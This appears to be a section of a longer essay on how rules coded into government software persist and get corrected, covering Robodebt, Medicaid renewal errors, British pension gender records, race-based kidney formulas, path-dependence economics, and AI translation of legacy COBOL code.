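Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, and it can even favour the claimant. Someone who claims all year and earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each of those fortnights, but averaging turns the earnings into A$100 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit at all. The big false debts fell on people who had worked for only part of the year or had irregular work. The method therefore worked worst for people who had done what the law encouraged. Australia had amended its social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work, according to Professor Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later inquiry (ANU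 Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports the inquiry's finding that officials had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom", and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence to support the result. Robodebt made averaging the general rule, with plans to apply it to more than 850,000 cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, concluded that the averages were neither accurate nor lawful.

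Lawyers in the social security department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow it. In 2017, Whiteford warned about averaging, and members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to strike down debts based on it, but the scheme carried on. Each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department avoided a binding precedent by not appealing.

In November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later, the court declared the claimant's debt unlawful. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

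### Families that Medicaid tested as a unit

American states must check regularly whether people on Medicaid still qualify. They must first try to do this automatically with information they already hold, and send a form only if that isn't enough. The law requires them to assess each person separately, but many states' software renewed a family automatically only if every member passed.

Suppose a mother and two children live on $3,000 a month in a state where the monthly income limit is $2,500 for parents and $5,000 for children. The state's records show that the children qualify and the mother might not. A correct program renews the children and sends the mother a form. The faulty one sends a form for all three, and if nobody returns it, all three lose their insurance. The error mostly hurt children because their income limits are higher, according to Georgetown University Center for Children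 and Families' *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids’ Coverage* (2023).

The unit that software tests for eligibility is a typical structural rule, and 30 governments had wrongly coded it as the household. Families generally apply on one form, which may have made the family seem the natural unit to test. Nobody has published when each state wrote the faulty code. Federal rules have required automatic renewals since 2014, so some of it could be that old. From 2020 until spring 2023, states kept nearly everyone enrolled because of the pandemic, so the fault could do little harm.

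The correction came quickly once the checks resumed. On 30 August 2023 the federal agency CMS told every state to look for the fault and report by 13 September. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had admitted to having it and were to reinstate nearly 500,000 people, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). CMS made them stop removing affected people for missing paperwork until they could do it lawfully. Reprogramming was slower. According to America's Essential Hospitals, a CMS official said it might take some states several months.

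The count relies on the states' own reports. Texas and Florida said they already assessed people individually, but Texas renewed hardly anyone automatically, so it had little opportunity to make this mistake. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) estimates that Texas had removed 500,000 to 750,000 children by then, more than the total number of people the 30 governments were reinstating.

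### Gender in British pension records

From 1954, transgender people in Britain wrote to the Ministry of Pensions asking it to correct the gender on their National Insurance cards, which they had to show to employers. Hicks (2019), in *Hacking the Cis-tem*, uses the ministry's files to show that it often agreed, though officials had to pretend that the person's sex had been recorded wrongly at birth. They also favoured people with white-collar jobs. Still, the corrected cards let some people find work. By the 1960s, the ministry's handwritten lists of people who had asked for a correction contained hundreds of names.

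In July 1962 the ministry launched a large new computer for more than 32 million pension accounts. It moved more of its work onto computers over the following years, and by the mid-1970s it had stopped changing the cards. A memo from June 1975 gives the reasons. Employers no longer needed to see a card, and a new one might encourage its holder to think that the department accepted the change and would pay benefits accordingly. Acceptance had financial consequences, because women received their state pension at 60 and men at 65. By 1980, the department had put a marker on the computer account of each person it knew to be transgender. The marker made the account fail an automatic check, so a special section had to deal with it by hand.

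Hicks argues that officials designed the limits to fit their own views, and rejects the explanation that the computer couldn't record a change of gender. The 1975 memo is strong evidence for Hicks's view, because its objection is to official recognition and not to any technical problem. The marker is weaker evidence, because an office with 32 million accounts might send a few hundred unusual ones to clerks whatever it thought of the people concerned, and manual handling could also have kept private details from ordinary staff. Hicks replies that officials had already written standard instructions for the common cases, so programmers could have coded those.

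The refusal lasted about 30 years. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in a case that partly concerned pension age. The Gender Recognition Act, which let people change their legal gender with a certificate, came into force on 4 April 2005, according to nidirect's *Equal treatment for State Pension for transgender people*. Later court judgments extended equal pension treatment to some people who had reached 60 before that date. In a 2017 judgment, the UK Supreme Court described a benefits database that about 140,000 people had permission to use. It records a person's current sex but also keeps their former one on record for life.

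*‘The computer won’t do that’* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) describes another British system, in which health service patients who change their gender marker must also get a new patient number, which can separate them from their old medical records. Somebody decided to tie the number to the marker, though this limit looks more technical than the previous one.

### The race term in kidney tests

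Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work partly from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Laboratory software converts this level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A result that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease.

From 1999 the formulas most American laboratories used also included race. Black participants in the studies behind them had higher creatinine on average at the same measured level of kidney function, so the formulas raised a Black patient's result by a fixed percentage. The increase was 21.2 per cent in the older formula, known as MDRD, and 15.9 per cent in its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI. For a man whose creatinine, *c*, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula is

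eGFR = 141 × (*c*/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 [only if Black].

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.50 gets a kidney function estimate of 54 if he is not Black and 62 if he is. Only the lower estimate falls below the threshold that indicates kidney disease, though the blood test result is the same. A higher estimate could also delay a patient's place on the transplant waiting list.

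American medical organisations began to reconsider the race term in 2019. On 23 September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new formula without it. The new formula gives both men in the example a result of 56. Some laboratories had already deleted the race term from the old formula, which would have given both men 54. In *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI*, Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) warn that deleting the term lowers results only for Black patients and could lead doctors to give some of them too little of a cancer drug or antibiotic.

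In the terms used for the invented benefit office, a programmer had to change a few parameters and delete one multiplication. But laboratories had to test the new formula, tell doctors about it, and make sure nobody mistook the jump between old and new results for a change in a patient's health. They also needed new standard codes for the results. Such codes normally take at least six months, but the committee in charge issued these within days, according to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024).

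The laboratory company CPL switched on 13 December 2021, 81 days after the recommendation. Surveys by the College of American Pathologists, and a count from the health-records company Epic, show how the others followed:

| Date | What was counted | Share using the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Laboratories surveyed | 30.3% |
| Late October 2022 | Recent laboratory reports in Epic's database | 70% |
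| 2023 | Laboratories surveyed | 65.8% |

In the March 2022 survey, more than half of the laboratories that hadn't switched were unsure when they would (Bonislawski, 2022). Some still use older formulas. Medical Lab Management's *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards* (2025) lists MDRD among the five common ones, although it describes the 2021 formula as the one seen most often. In April 2026, the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *eGFR Calculation and Reporting Changes* (2026) still offered laboratories a template letter announcing the switch, so some may not have switched yet.

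This was fast for the field. The 2009 formula had been a technical improvement with no public campaign behind it, and ten years later only 34 per cent of laboratories in a survey used it. Another 23 per cent used formulas that were unsuitable for modern creatinine measurements. The new formula reached almost twice the share of laboratories in about a fifth of the time. The programming work was similar, so the difference probably came from public pressure and the organisations that coordinated the change.

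Not everyone agrees the old rule was a mistake. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that the task force's push for immediate adoption prevented debate, and that the same result from the new formula now corresponds to different measured kidney function in Black patients than in others. The new formula also gives most other patients slightly higher results. Up to 29 per cent of the patients studied in *When equations disagree* (2025) no longer met the criteria for kidney disease after the switch, which could delay treatment for some of them. The task force knew the change involved trade-offs and still judged that race should not enter the calculation. The stakes were large for Black patients, since applying the new formula nationally would reclassify an estimated 584,000 Black adults to a more advanced stage of kidney disease.

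### Whether the software prolonged the rules

| Rule | In use from | Problem known | Corrected | People affected | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: limits for cancer patients | Probably September 2004 | May 2005 at the latest | March 2007 | No count for this rule | Lawsuits, press, federal claims for money |
| Michigan: automatic fraud findings | October 2013 | By mid-2014, or should have been | August 2015 | At least 20,000 | Lawsuits, press, a state audit |
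| Australia: Robodebt averaging | 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 | More than 400,000 | A court case |
| Medicaid: renewal by household | Unknown, perhaps 2014 | August 2023 | Removals paused in September 2023, code later | Nearly 500,000 | A federal order |
| Britain: no change of gender on pension records | Mid-1970s | From the start | After April 2005 | Hundreds known to the ministry | A European court ruling and a new law |
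| US laboratories: race term | 1999 | Widely disputed from 2019 | From December 2021, about two-thirds of laboratories by 2023 | 584,000 Black adults reclassified if all laboratories switch | Medical organisations and public pressure |

The two longest delays after officials knew of the problem were in Britain and Australia, and in both cases officials wanted to keep the rule. The Australian government could stop relying on averages almost as soon as it decided to, so its software didn't cause the delay. Michigan likewise only needed to have a person check the computer's findings before accusing anyone. Its delay of a year or more before making that change is better explained by officials who didn't investigate, or didn't want to, than by code they couldn't change.

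The Colorado case is the best evidence that software itself can prolong a rule. The state had no evident wish to deny Medicaid to cancer patients, and it was losing money and facing lawsuits, yet the correction took 22 months after the newspaper report. But the system was less than a year old when the fault became public. The delay came from a rushed launch that left hundreds of errors to fix at once, and an old system with well-tested rules might have had fewer errors.

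Software also prolongs rules by hiding them. The Medicaid fault may have lasted for years because letters to families gave no sign that a program had tested family members together, and each family saw only its own case. Once CMS asked states about the fault, most of those that had it found it within two weeks. A list of known faults leaves out those that nobody has found, so it will make such errors look shorter-lived than they are.

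Officials can also use a computer as an excuse. The British ministry wrote to people that a new card was no longer necessary under the new arrangements, but its internal memo objected to recognising those people at all. Someone who saw only the letter might have blamed the computer system. An agency's own account of what its software can't do is therefore weak evidence unless programmers or internal papers support it.

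### Correcting everyone at once

Programmers can correct a rule for everybody in one night if a single program applies it, whereas a correction to a rule that thousands of clerks apply from memory has to reach each of them. The spread of the new kidney formula is an example. Labcorp and Quest, which together handle over 40 per cent of American test volume, switched in February and July 2022 respectively, and the health system for military veterans required the formula from April. These changes help to explain why 70 per cent of the reports in Epic's database could use the formula by October, although only 30 per cent of laboratories had switched by March and another 18 per cent expected to by the end of the year. Thousands of small laboratories, each with its own software and budget, accounted for much of the remaining delay.

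Central code also spreads mistakes efficiently, as Colorado found when it extended its new system from a few counties to the whole state. Changing a program does not undo its past decisions. Michigan was still reviewing old fraud cases in 2017, almost two years after it stopped the automatic findings. After the kidney formula changed, the board of the American transplant network had to order hospitals to recalculate how long Black patients should have been waiting, because the old formula had kept some of them off the waiting list.

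A central correction also needs someone at the centre willing to make it. Clerks who hear that a tribunal has rejected a practice may quietly drop it, office by office, but Robodebt gave them little chance to do so. The Australian tribunal could cancel a debt only for a person who appealed, and meanwhile the scheme kept issuing new debts calculated in the same way. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has raised a similar worry about automated judging, which could stop the law from developing through individual cases.

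## Why revision is slow

In Britain and Australia, the longest delays came from officials who wanted to keep the rule. Elsewhere, people with authority wanted a change but still waited years for it. Several causes, often acting together, can produce such delays, but each leaves different evidence in schedules, budgets and test results.

### Connections and lost knowledge

The Individual Master File exchanges data through 37 interfaces, and a replacement would have to work with almost all of them on the day it took over. If each interface had a 98 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance of all 37 being ready would be 0.98^37, or about 47 per cent, so the project would probably be late.

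Connections also determine the order of work. The US Energy Department wants to replace a 25-year-old personnel system, but must first move several functions that depend heavily on it to a new platform, according to the department's comments in GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the review that listed the 69 federal systems. The department expects to finish the move in December 2026 and will only then start formal planning for the rest. The Indian Health Service can't give a firm date for its new patient-records system until it knows how many tribal and urban Indian organisations will take part.

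If connections are the main cause, schedules slip because they depend on someone else's schedule, while changes inside a single program go through quickly. Lost knowledge slows small changes too. Eight of the 11 systems that GAO ranked as most critical use outdated programming languages, and agencies may have to pay extra for people who know them. An agency can train more COBOL programmers, but it is harder to recover the reasons for what the code does. A new programmer may see that a program subtracts 14 from a number of days and not know whether this comes from a statute, a court ruling or the schedule of a printing firm that has since closed. If nobody else knows either, the safest course is to leave the line alone, or to copy it into a replacement that is required to work the same way. Projects with this problem spend most of their time on analysis and testing, and little on writing code.

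### Blame, money and suppliers

A failed launch harms people on a particular day, and they can complain to the press, whereas the harm from delay is spread over years and many of the people affected don't know they are losing anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to replace its health-records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow results. In the fourth, it installed a new system at five medical centres, then paused in April 2023 after clinicians and veterans complained. It added one more centre in March 2024, and that December it announced plans to resume at four others. The pause was a reasonable response to the complaints, but patients elsewhere had never seen a better system, so they could hardly complain about not having one.

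Agencies seldom estimate what delay costs. One exception is the Education Department, where keeping one student-aid system longer than planned was estimated to cost at least $26.5 million. When fear of blame causes a delay, we would expect officials to postpone late in the project, when the new system is nearly ready and someone has to sign off on it. The IRS postponed its Java engine at this stage in 2024.

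Budgets also favour what already exists. The 24 largest federal agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 per cent of their technology budgets, on running and maintaining their technology in fiscal year 2025. That total includes modern systems that work well, so it isn't proof that old systems use up the money for new ones. Nobody knows the share that goes to legacy systems, because the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to report it. The 11 most critical legacy systems together cost about $754 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the total.

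Plans that never got money are better evidence. In 2015 the Defense Department had a plan to modernise its contract system from 1964. Officials tried for years to get funding, but other projects in the department took priority. A federal fund for modernisation now exists, and by April 2025 its board had approved 69 projects worth over $1 billion. GAO found in December 2023 that 24 projects were expected to save about $756 million in total and had so far saved $14.8 million, or 2 per cent. Savings mostly come after a project ends, so this share should rise, but a budget official who sees it may well prefer to keep paying for upkeep. If lack of money is the main obstacle, work should start soon after the money arrives. The IRS had spent $2 billion on modernising the Individual Master File by 2024 and still hadn't replaced it, so its delay needs another explanation.

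Suppliers may want an old system to stay because they earn money from it. Businesses understood this long before software. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges, the widths between the rails. A gauge becomes more useful to a railway as its neighbours adopt it, and according to the review, people at the time knew this and tried to make their own gauge the standard. To see whether a software supplier has similar power, we can check the contract for who holds the source code, who may change it and what it costs to leave. The Dutch tax office would have had to pay about 200 million euros to cancel its VAT contract. But there is little evidence that a supplier held up any of the rule changes in the tax and benefit cases.

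Legislators may also abandon a change that they expect to be delayed, as the US Congress did when it chose a flat $600 over a share of wages. Hildebrandt describes a more deliberate version, in which legislators write a law in ordinary language but word it so that programmers can easily translate it into code. This can be good practice, because a precise definition of income helps claimants as well as programmers. But it is also the hardest cause to detect, because the law and the program agree from the first day. Any evidence will be in abandoned drafts and in agencies' memos about what their systems can do.

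### How a worse option stays in place

A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more useful to the next, for example because more people learn to repair it or write programs for it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies even if they all choose sensibly. His 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes adopters who choose one after another. Each must choose when their old equipment wears out, takes whichever technology offers the most at that moment, and keeps it.

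In the simplest version, all adopters want the same thing. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more to each successive user, while technology B is worth 8 to its first user and 3 more to each successive user.

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Value of B if everyone so far had chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 8 | A | 8 |
| 2nd | 11 | 8 | A | 11 |
| 3rd | 12 | 8 | A | 14 |
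| 10th | 19 | 8 | A | 35 |

The first ten adopters get a total of 145. They would have got 215 if they had all chosen B, but no one adopts B because its first user would have to accept less.

After ten adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next adopter and B is still worth 8, so a subsidy of 5 for B would change nothing. A subsidy of just over 12 would persuade the next adopter to choose B, which would make B worth 11 to the one after. The government could then pay a little over 9, 6 and 3 to the next three adopters. The two technologies would then be level, and after one more adoption of B, people would choose it without a subsidy. Arthur points out that small subsidies fail in such a market and large ones can drive out the leading technology.

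When adopters have different preferences, chance can decide which technology takes over. Suppose half of them initially value technology A at 2 more than B, the other half value B at 2 more than A, and each adoption makes the chosen technology worth 1 more to everyone. If they arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin flips. Once one technology is three ahead, which takes nine adoptions on average, everyone who follows will choose it, including those who initially preferred the other. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which. Arthur adds in the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that people's expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the effect.

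Old government software more closely resembles a case that Arthur describes but does not model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time circumstances change, too much else has been built around it to replace it easily. Arthur's examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

Arthur's model also needs adapting, because its adopters are independent buyers, whereas the head of a tax agency can order everyone to switch. We can treat each new program in the agency as an adopter. Its programmers can take data from the big old file, which dozens of other programs use, or from a new one that few programs use yet. The old file is usually more convenient, and each program that uses it makes it harder to remove. *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?* (David, 1994) extends path dependence to organisations in a similar way,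 comparing the channels and codes through which they share information to long-lasting capital assets. An office that has always counted income by the month has forms, training and habits to match, and would have to replace those as well as the program.

### When persistence is a mistake

In the example, B would have been better from the start, but switching to it after ten adoptions of A can still be a mistake. After a switch, the 11th adopter gets 8 instead of 20, the 12th gets 11 instead of 21, and so on. Adopters get more than they would under A only from the 18th onwards, and the total gains equal the total losses at the 23rd. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if more than 13 adopters are still to come. With fewer, it is sensible to stay with A, even if everyone regrets the original choice.

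Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that writers on lock-in often ignore the difference between persistence and inefficiency. An early choice can last without doing any harm if the alternatives were no better. It can also turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, in which case people may regret the choice but didn't make an avoidable error. Persistence proves inefficiency only if people knew of a better option they could feasibly adopt, it was worth the cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together, and they still didn't adopt it.

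The QWERTY keyboard shows how demanding this test is. Paul David had repeated a claim that retraining typists on Dvorak, a rival layout, would pay for itself within ten days. If so, any employer could have profited by retraining its staff, and QWERTY's survival would be very puzzling. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute David's account.

The age of the IRS's Individual Master File doesn't by itself show that the agency made an avoidable mistake. The system's designers chose magnetic tape and assembly language in the 1960s, before today's databases existed. Keeping the system was an avoidable mistake only if, at some later date, a replacement was worth its full cost and the IRS could have carried it out.

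The objection gives less reason to trust that governments will correct such mistakes. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get stuck with inferior options, but added that less is known about "nonmarket contexts". A company with a bad system has a reason to switch because it can lose customers to a rival. A tax agency lacks that reason because taxpayers can't file their returns with another agency.

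### When waiting is worth it

Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm will keep an old machine as long as running it costs less per item than buying and running a new one. Software needs one more term, because a new system can fail. An agency should replace a system when

*G* > *C* + *pL*,

where *G* is the value today of all the future gains, *C* is the cost of conversion, *p* is the chance that the launch goes badly wrong, and *L* is the loss if it does.

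Suppose a benefit office can replace its system for 100 million. The new system would bring gains worth 12 million a year for 15 years, from cheaper upkeep and from claimants getting new rules sooner. Discounted at 4 per cent a year, these gains are worth about 133 million today. A bad launch would cost 400 million in late or wrong payments and emergency repairs, though the office would eventually get the system working and receive the gains.

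- If the risk of failure is 5 per cent, the total cost is 100 + 0.05 × 400 = 120 million, so the office should replace the system.
- If the risk is 10 per cent, the total cost is 100 + 0.10 × 400 = 140 million, so it should not.

In this example, the break-even risk of failure is a little over 8 per cent. A system with a 10 per cent chance of failing is therefore too risky, even though it would save a third more than it costs if nothing went wrong.

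The office could also spend 5 million on a year of testing that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Replacing the system after that year would be worth about 13 million, or 12.9 million in today's money, which leaves 7.9 million after the cost of testing. Replacing it now would lose 6.6 million. Testing first is therefore the best of the three options. If managers compare replacing the system now only with doing nothing, they will do nothing every year and never pay for the tests.

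The same reasoning applies to the IRS's 2024 decision to keep the old system for another filing season, at a cost of up to $70 million. If a failed season would have cost $2 billion, an invented but plausible figure, the delay would have been worth it as long as it cut the chance of failure by at least 3.5 percentage points.

The rule can also go wrong if officials leave out some of the risks or gains. Waiting may increase the risk of failure, for example because the people who understand the old code retire. At a 15 per cent risk, the total cost in the example rises to 160 million. The old system might also break down, so the gains from replacing it should include avoiding that. A project can also end with no new system at all, as Australia's abandoned payment engine did, in which case the agency loses the gains as well as the money.

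The decision also depends on whose gains the office counts. Suppose that 7 of the 12 million a year are savings for the office and the other 5 go to claimants. The office's share is worth only about 78 million today, so if it considers only its own budget, it will refuse to spend 100 million even if there is no risk. At a 5 per cent risk, the country as a whole would gain from the replacement, so refusing would be an avoidable mistake of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis ask for. The remedy would be for the legislature to pay for the claimants' share.

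### Whether code itself freezes the law

Two legal scholars argue that putting law into code makes it harder to change, even apart from the usual problems of money and planning. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) is about courts in which human judges work with AI. American judges develop the common law, which is law based on earlier court decisions, by making small adjustments from case to case. They also change their minds, and they retire and are replaced by younger judges, whereas a program trained on old cases doesn't change unless somebody retrains it.

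Crootof calls the result technological-legal lock-in. Once a rule is in an algorithm, bureaucratic habit and lobbying may protect it, creating what Crootof calls a "technological deep state" that resists a new government's policies. People may also fail to notice that anyone chose the rule. In an experiment that Crootof cites, programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits in New York. Programmers told to follow the letter of the law wrote code that issued an average of 498 tickets. In the same scenario, code from those told to follow the law's intent issued an average of 1.5. A driver who received a ticket wouldn't know which instruction the programmers had received.

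A human judge could overrule the program, but Crootof doubts this would be enough. Judges may trust the program too much or lose practice in deciding for themselves. They are also supposed to step in only for unusual cases, so they may not react when changing attitudes make the ordinary result look unfair.

The best reply is that institutions can schedule updates. Crootof cites law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years, and also suggests compulsory updates, planned obsolescence and a budget for both. The record of old software supports this reply when a legislature orders the change, since the IRS updates its programs every year for new tax law. The record is less reassuring for the common law, because judges make small adjustments that nobody orders, and an agency that waits for an instruction before changing its program will miss them.

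Hildebrandt argues that code-driven law "freezes the future" because programmers must settle what each word covers before any cases arise. Hildebrandt also expects that if many people whose cases don't fit the code go to court, automation will stop saving money, and legislators may respond by restricting the right to appeal. The frozen interpretation would then last because the law limits challenges to it.

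Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, replies that this is a gap in present technology rather than an inherent feature of code. Designers could separate the making, interpretation and application of a rule. They should assume that any program will contain mistakes, and build in ways for people to appeal decisions and for courts to overrule the program. Robodebt shows why a program needs both, since appeals cancelled individual debts but didn't stop the averaging. Sileno accepts that deciding who has the power to intervene is a governance problem, so better technology would not have helped if the Australian government had kept that power for itself.

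Ződi and Bódig (2025) reply differently to Hildebrandt and others in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* They focus on technology that makes a rule impossible to break, such as a golf cart that can't leave its path, and argue that the practical problem is how to balance such controls with other ways of guiding behaviour. Most legal rules still depend on officials, courts and ordinary people to work. In Michigan, for example, the agency ended automatic fraud findings by requiring a person to approve each one, while the rest of the program carried on.

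### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can produce the same six-year delay, so the length alone tells us little. Three questions help to separate them:

1. Had someone with authority decided to change the rule? If not, officials may have wanted to keep it, or legislators may have dropped the change because of advice about the software.
2. Was money available? If a finished plan waited for funding and work began when it came, the budget was probably the cause.
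3. Did similar rules that people administered on paper change sooner? If they did, despite equal support and funding, the software becomes a likelier explanation.

| Case | Decision to change? | Money available? | Sooner without the software? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Robodebt averaging, before November 2019 | No | Not the obstacle | No comparison | The government wanted the rule |
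| US: wage-based unemployment supplement, 2020 | No, partly on advice about software | Yes | No comparison | Software and disagreement over the amount |
| US: Defense Department contract system | Yes, a plan in 2015 | No | No comparison | Budget |
| Colorado: limits for cancer patients | Yes, as the law never allowed them | Yes | Partly, since caseworkers got round some wrong rules | Too many errors to correct at once |
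| Britain: gender on pension records | No | Not the obstacle | Yes, on paper cards | Officials' views |

The British case shows why the third question isn't enough by itself. The ministry stopped correcting cards as it moved its records onto computers, which suggests that the software was the cause, but its 1975 memo suggests that the officials were. A fair comparison needs two cases with the same rule, in the same years, under people who want the same thing, and such pairs are rare.

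Rules on paper can last a long time. In May 2016, GAO recommended that the White House budget office finish its draft guidance telling agencies to identify and assess their old systems. Issuing the guidance didn't require changing any software, but the office still hadn't issued it in April 2025, and had said in 2024 that it didn't intend to issue any more guidance on the subject. Crootof mentions federal cocaine law, which set very different sentences for the solid and powdered forms of the drug. Campaigners were still fighting it after 20 years.

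The two Social Security rules that Congress abolished in January 2025 had been law for more than 40 years, and the agency removed their effects from most people's payments within six months. For most of those 40 years Congress hadn't decided to change the rules, so the two figures don't measure how much harder it is to change statutes than software. Someone who looked only at the age of the code would have found rules from 1977 and 1983 in an old system and might easily have blamed the system for their survival.

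Constitutions are a closer comparison with value lock-in, because the people who write them often intend to bind their successors. Crootof accepts that a society may have good reasons to make some rules hard to change, and could use code to do so. A constitution usually includes an amendment procedure, so its opponents know what majority they need. Nobody decided how hard it should be to change a monthly accounting period in a benefit program, and officials may find out only when they ask the programmers for an estimate.

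## What makes old rules cheaper to change: readable legal code and AI translation

The size of that estimate depends partly on where earlier programmers put the rule. Some designs let office staff change a rule without changing the code, and a few let lawyers read the code and check it against the statute. For programs without either feature, AI has made it much cheaper to find out what the code does and translate it into a modern language.

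### Rules kept outside the program

The simplest design is a table of dated parameters. In the invented benefit office, one row would give an income limit of 1,200 up to 31 December, and the next would give 1,300 from 1 January. The program looks up the limit for the month of each claim, so a December claim that arrives in February still gets the December limit. Staff can enter the new figure on the day the legislature votes for it. If the program stored only one figure, staff would have to change it on New Year's Eve, and the office would then judge late claims by the wrong limit.

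A rules engine stores whole conditions in a similar way. One entry might be that a claim is approved if the person lives in the state and has an income below the limit. A general program reads the entries and applies them to each claim. Staff can add a savings limit without a programmer, as long as the office already records savings. They still can't switch from monthly to weekly income, because the records don't include weekly income. The system's designers have to guess which parts of the law will change.

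Rules that are easy to edit can still stay wrong for a long time. Colorado kept benefit rules in decision tables, and some unlawful rules may have stayed there for 30 months.

### A language for French tax

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates income tax in its own programming language, M. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). M and its compiler, the program that turns M code into something a computer can run, date from 1990.

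Thirty years later, M had itself become a legacy system. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko's *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that the authority was losing expertise and relied on workarounds to apply the latest tax changes. Programmers had written some of the workarounds by hand in C, a general-purpose language, instead of in M, which was designed for this work.

The researchers first studied the existing system to work out a formal semantics for M, an exact definition of what each instruction does, even in awkward cases such as a blank box on a tax return. They then wrote Mlang, a new compiler that follows this definition and can turn the authority's M code into Python, a popular modern language. A second new language, M++, helped to replace the workarounds in C. The authority could therefore keep its tax rules and replace the software that ran them. By the time the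 paper appeared, the authority was officially moving its live system to Mlang.

Merigoux and colleagues checked Mlang against the authority's private tests. Passing them shows that the new compiler gives the answers the authority expects, but not that those answers are lawful. If an M rule misstated the tax code and the test's expected answer had the same error, Mlang would still pass.

According to *Programming Languages and Law*, a larger benefit is that people can understand and debate French tax law in new ways. For example, an economist could work out who would lose from a reform by running the tax authority's own rules on a sample of households instead of writing an approximation.

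### Law that lawyers can check

Two of the same researchers also worked on a language for writing new legal programs, which *Catala* (2021) introduces. Programmers and lawyers go through a statute together and put the code for each article directly below its text. Laws often state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later, and Catala code can have the same structure. If the benefit office had a higher income limit for parents, the rule might look like this:

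```
scope Benefit:
  definition income_limit equals $1,200

  exception definition income_limit
    under condition claimant.has_child
    consequence equals $1,500
```

A lawyer who has never programmed can compare these lines with the statute. If the legislature later sets a limit of $1,600 for disabled claimants, the programmer adds another exception without changing the existing lines.

A disabled parent now falls under both exceptions. Catala reports a conflict, so somebody has to ask which limit the legislature intended. In an ordinary program, the limit would depend on which condition the programmer happened to test first, and perhaps nobody would notice that there had been a choice.

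The researchers wrote France's family benefit rules in Catala from the law itself, which let them find an error in the official implementation. Mlang was tested against the authority's existing results, so its tests were much less likely to expose this kind of error.

Catala suits laws that already amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit formulas. When a law uses a word like "reasonable", the programmer still has to make the choice that worries Hildebrandt, though a lawyer can at least see what was chosen. Somebody also has to go through every article by hand, which is a lot of work for 3,500 pages.

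### How well AI translates COBOL

On 19 October 2026, OpenAI published results for AI models that translate COBOL. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* covers languages with relatively little code and documentation for models to learn from. OpenAI notes that the original developers of such software may have left and that important business rules may survive only in the code.

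The models had to convert COBOL programs into C++, Python, Rust, Java or Kotlin while preserving their behaviour, including how they rounded surplus decimals and handled missing records. A migration counted as a success only if it passed every test. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 97.9 per cent when set to reason at length and 86.6 per cent at low effort, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026).

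If an agency had 1,000 programs of similar difficulty, about 21 would fail at least one test at the higher setting and 134 at the lower. Those failures would be easier to deal with than errors the tests missed. These are a vendor's figures for its own models, and OpenAI says experts must still review the code and test it fully against the business rules and connected systems.

Models score lower on an outside benchmark, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026). They translated ten COBOL programs into Java and 30 programs between modern languages, and hidden tests checked the results. As of 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led, passing 69.8 per cent of the tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 65.1 per cent.

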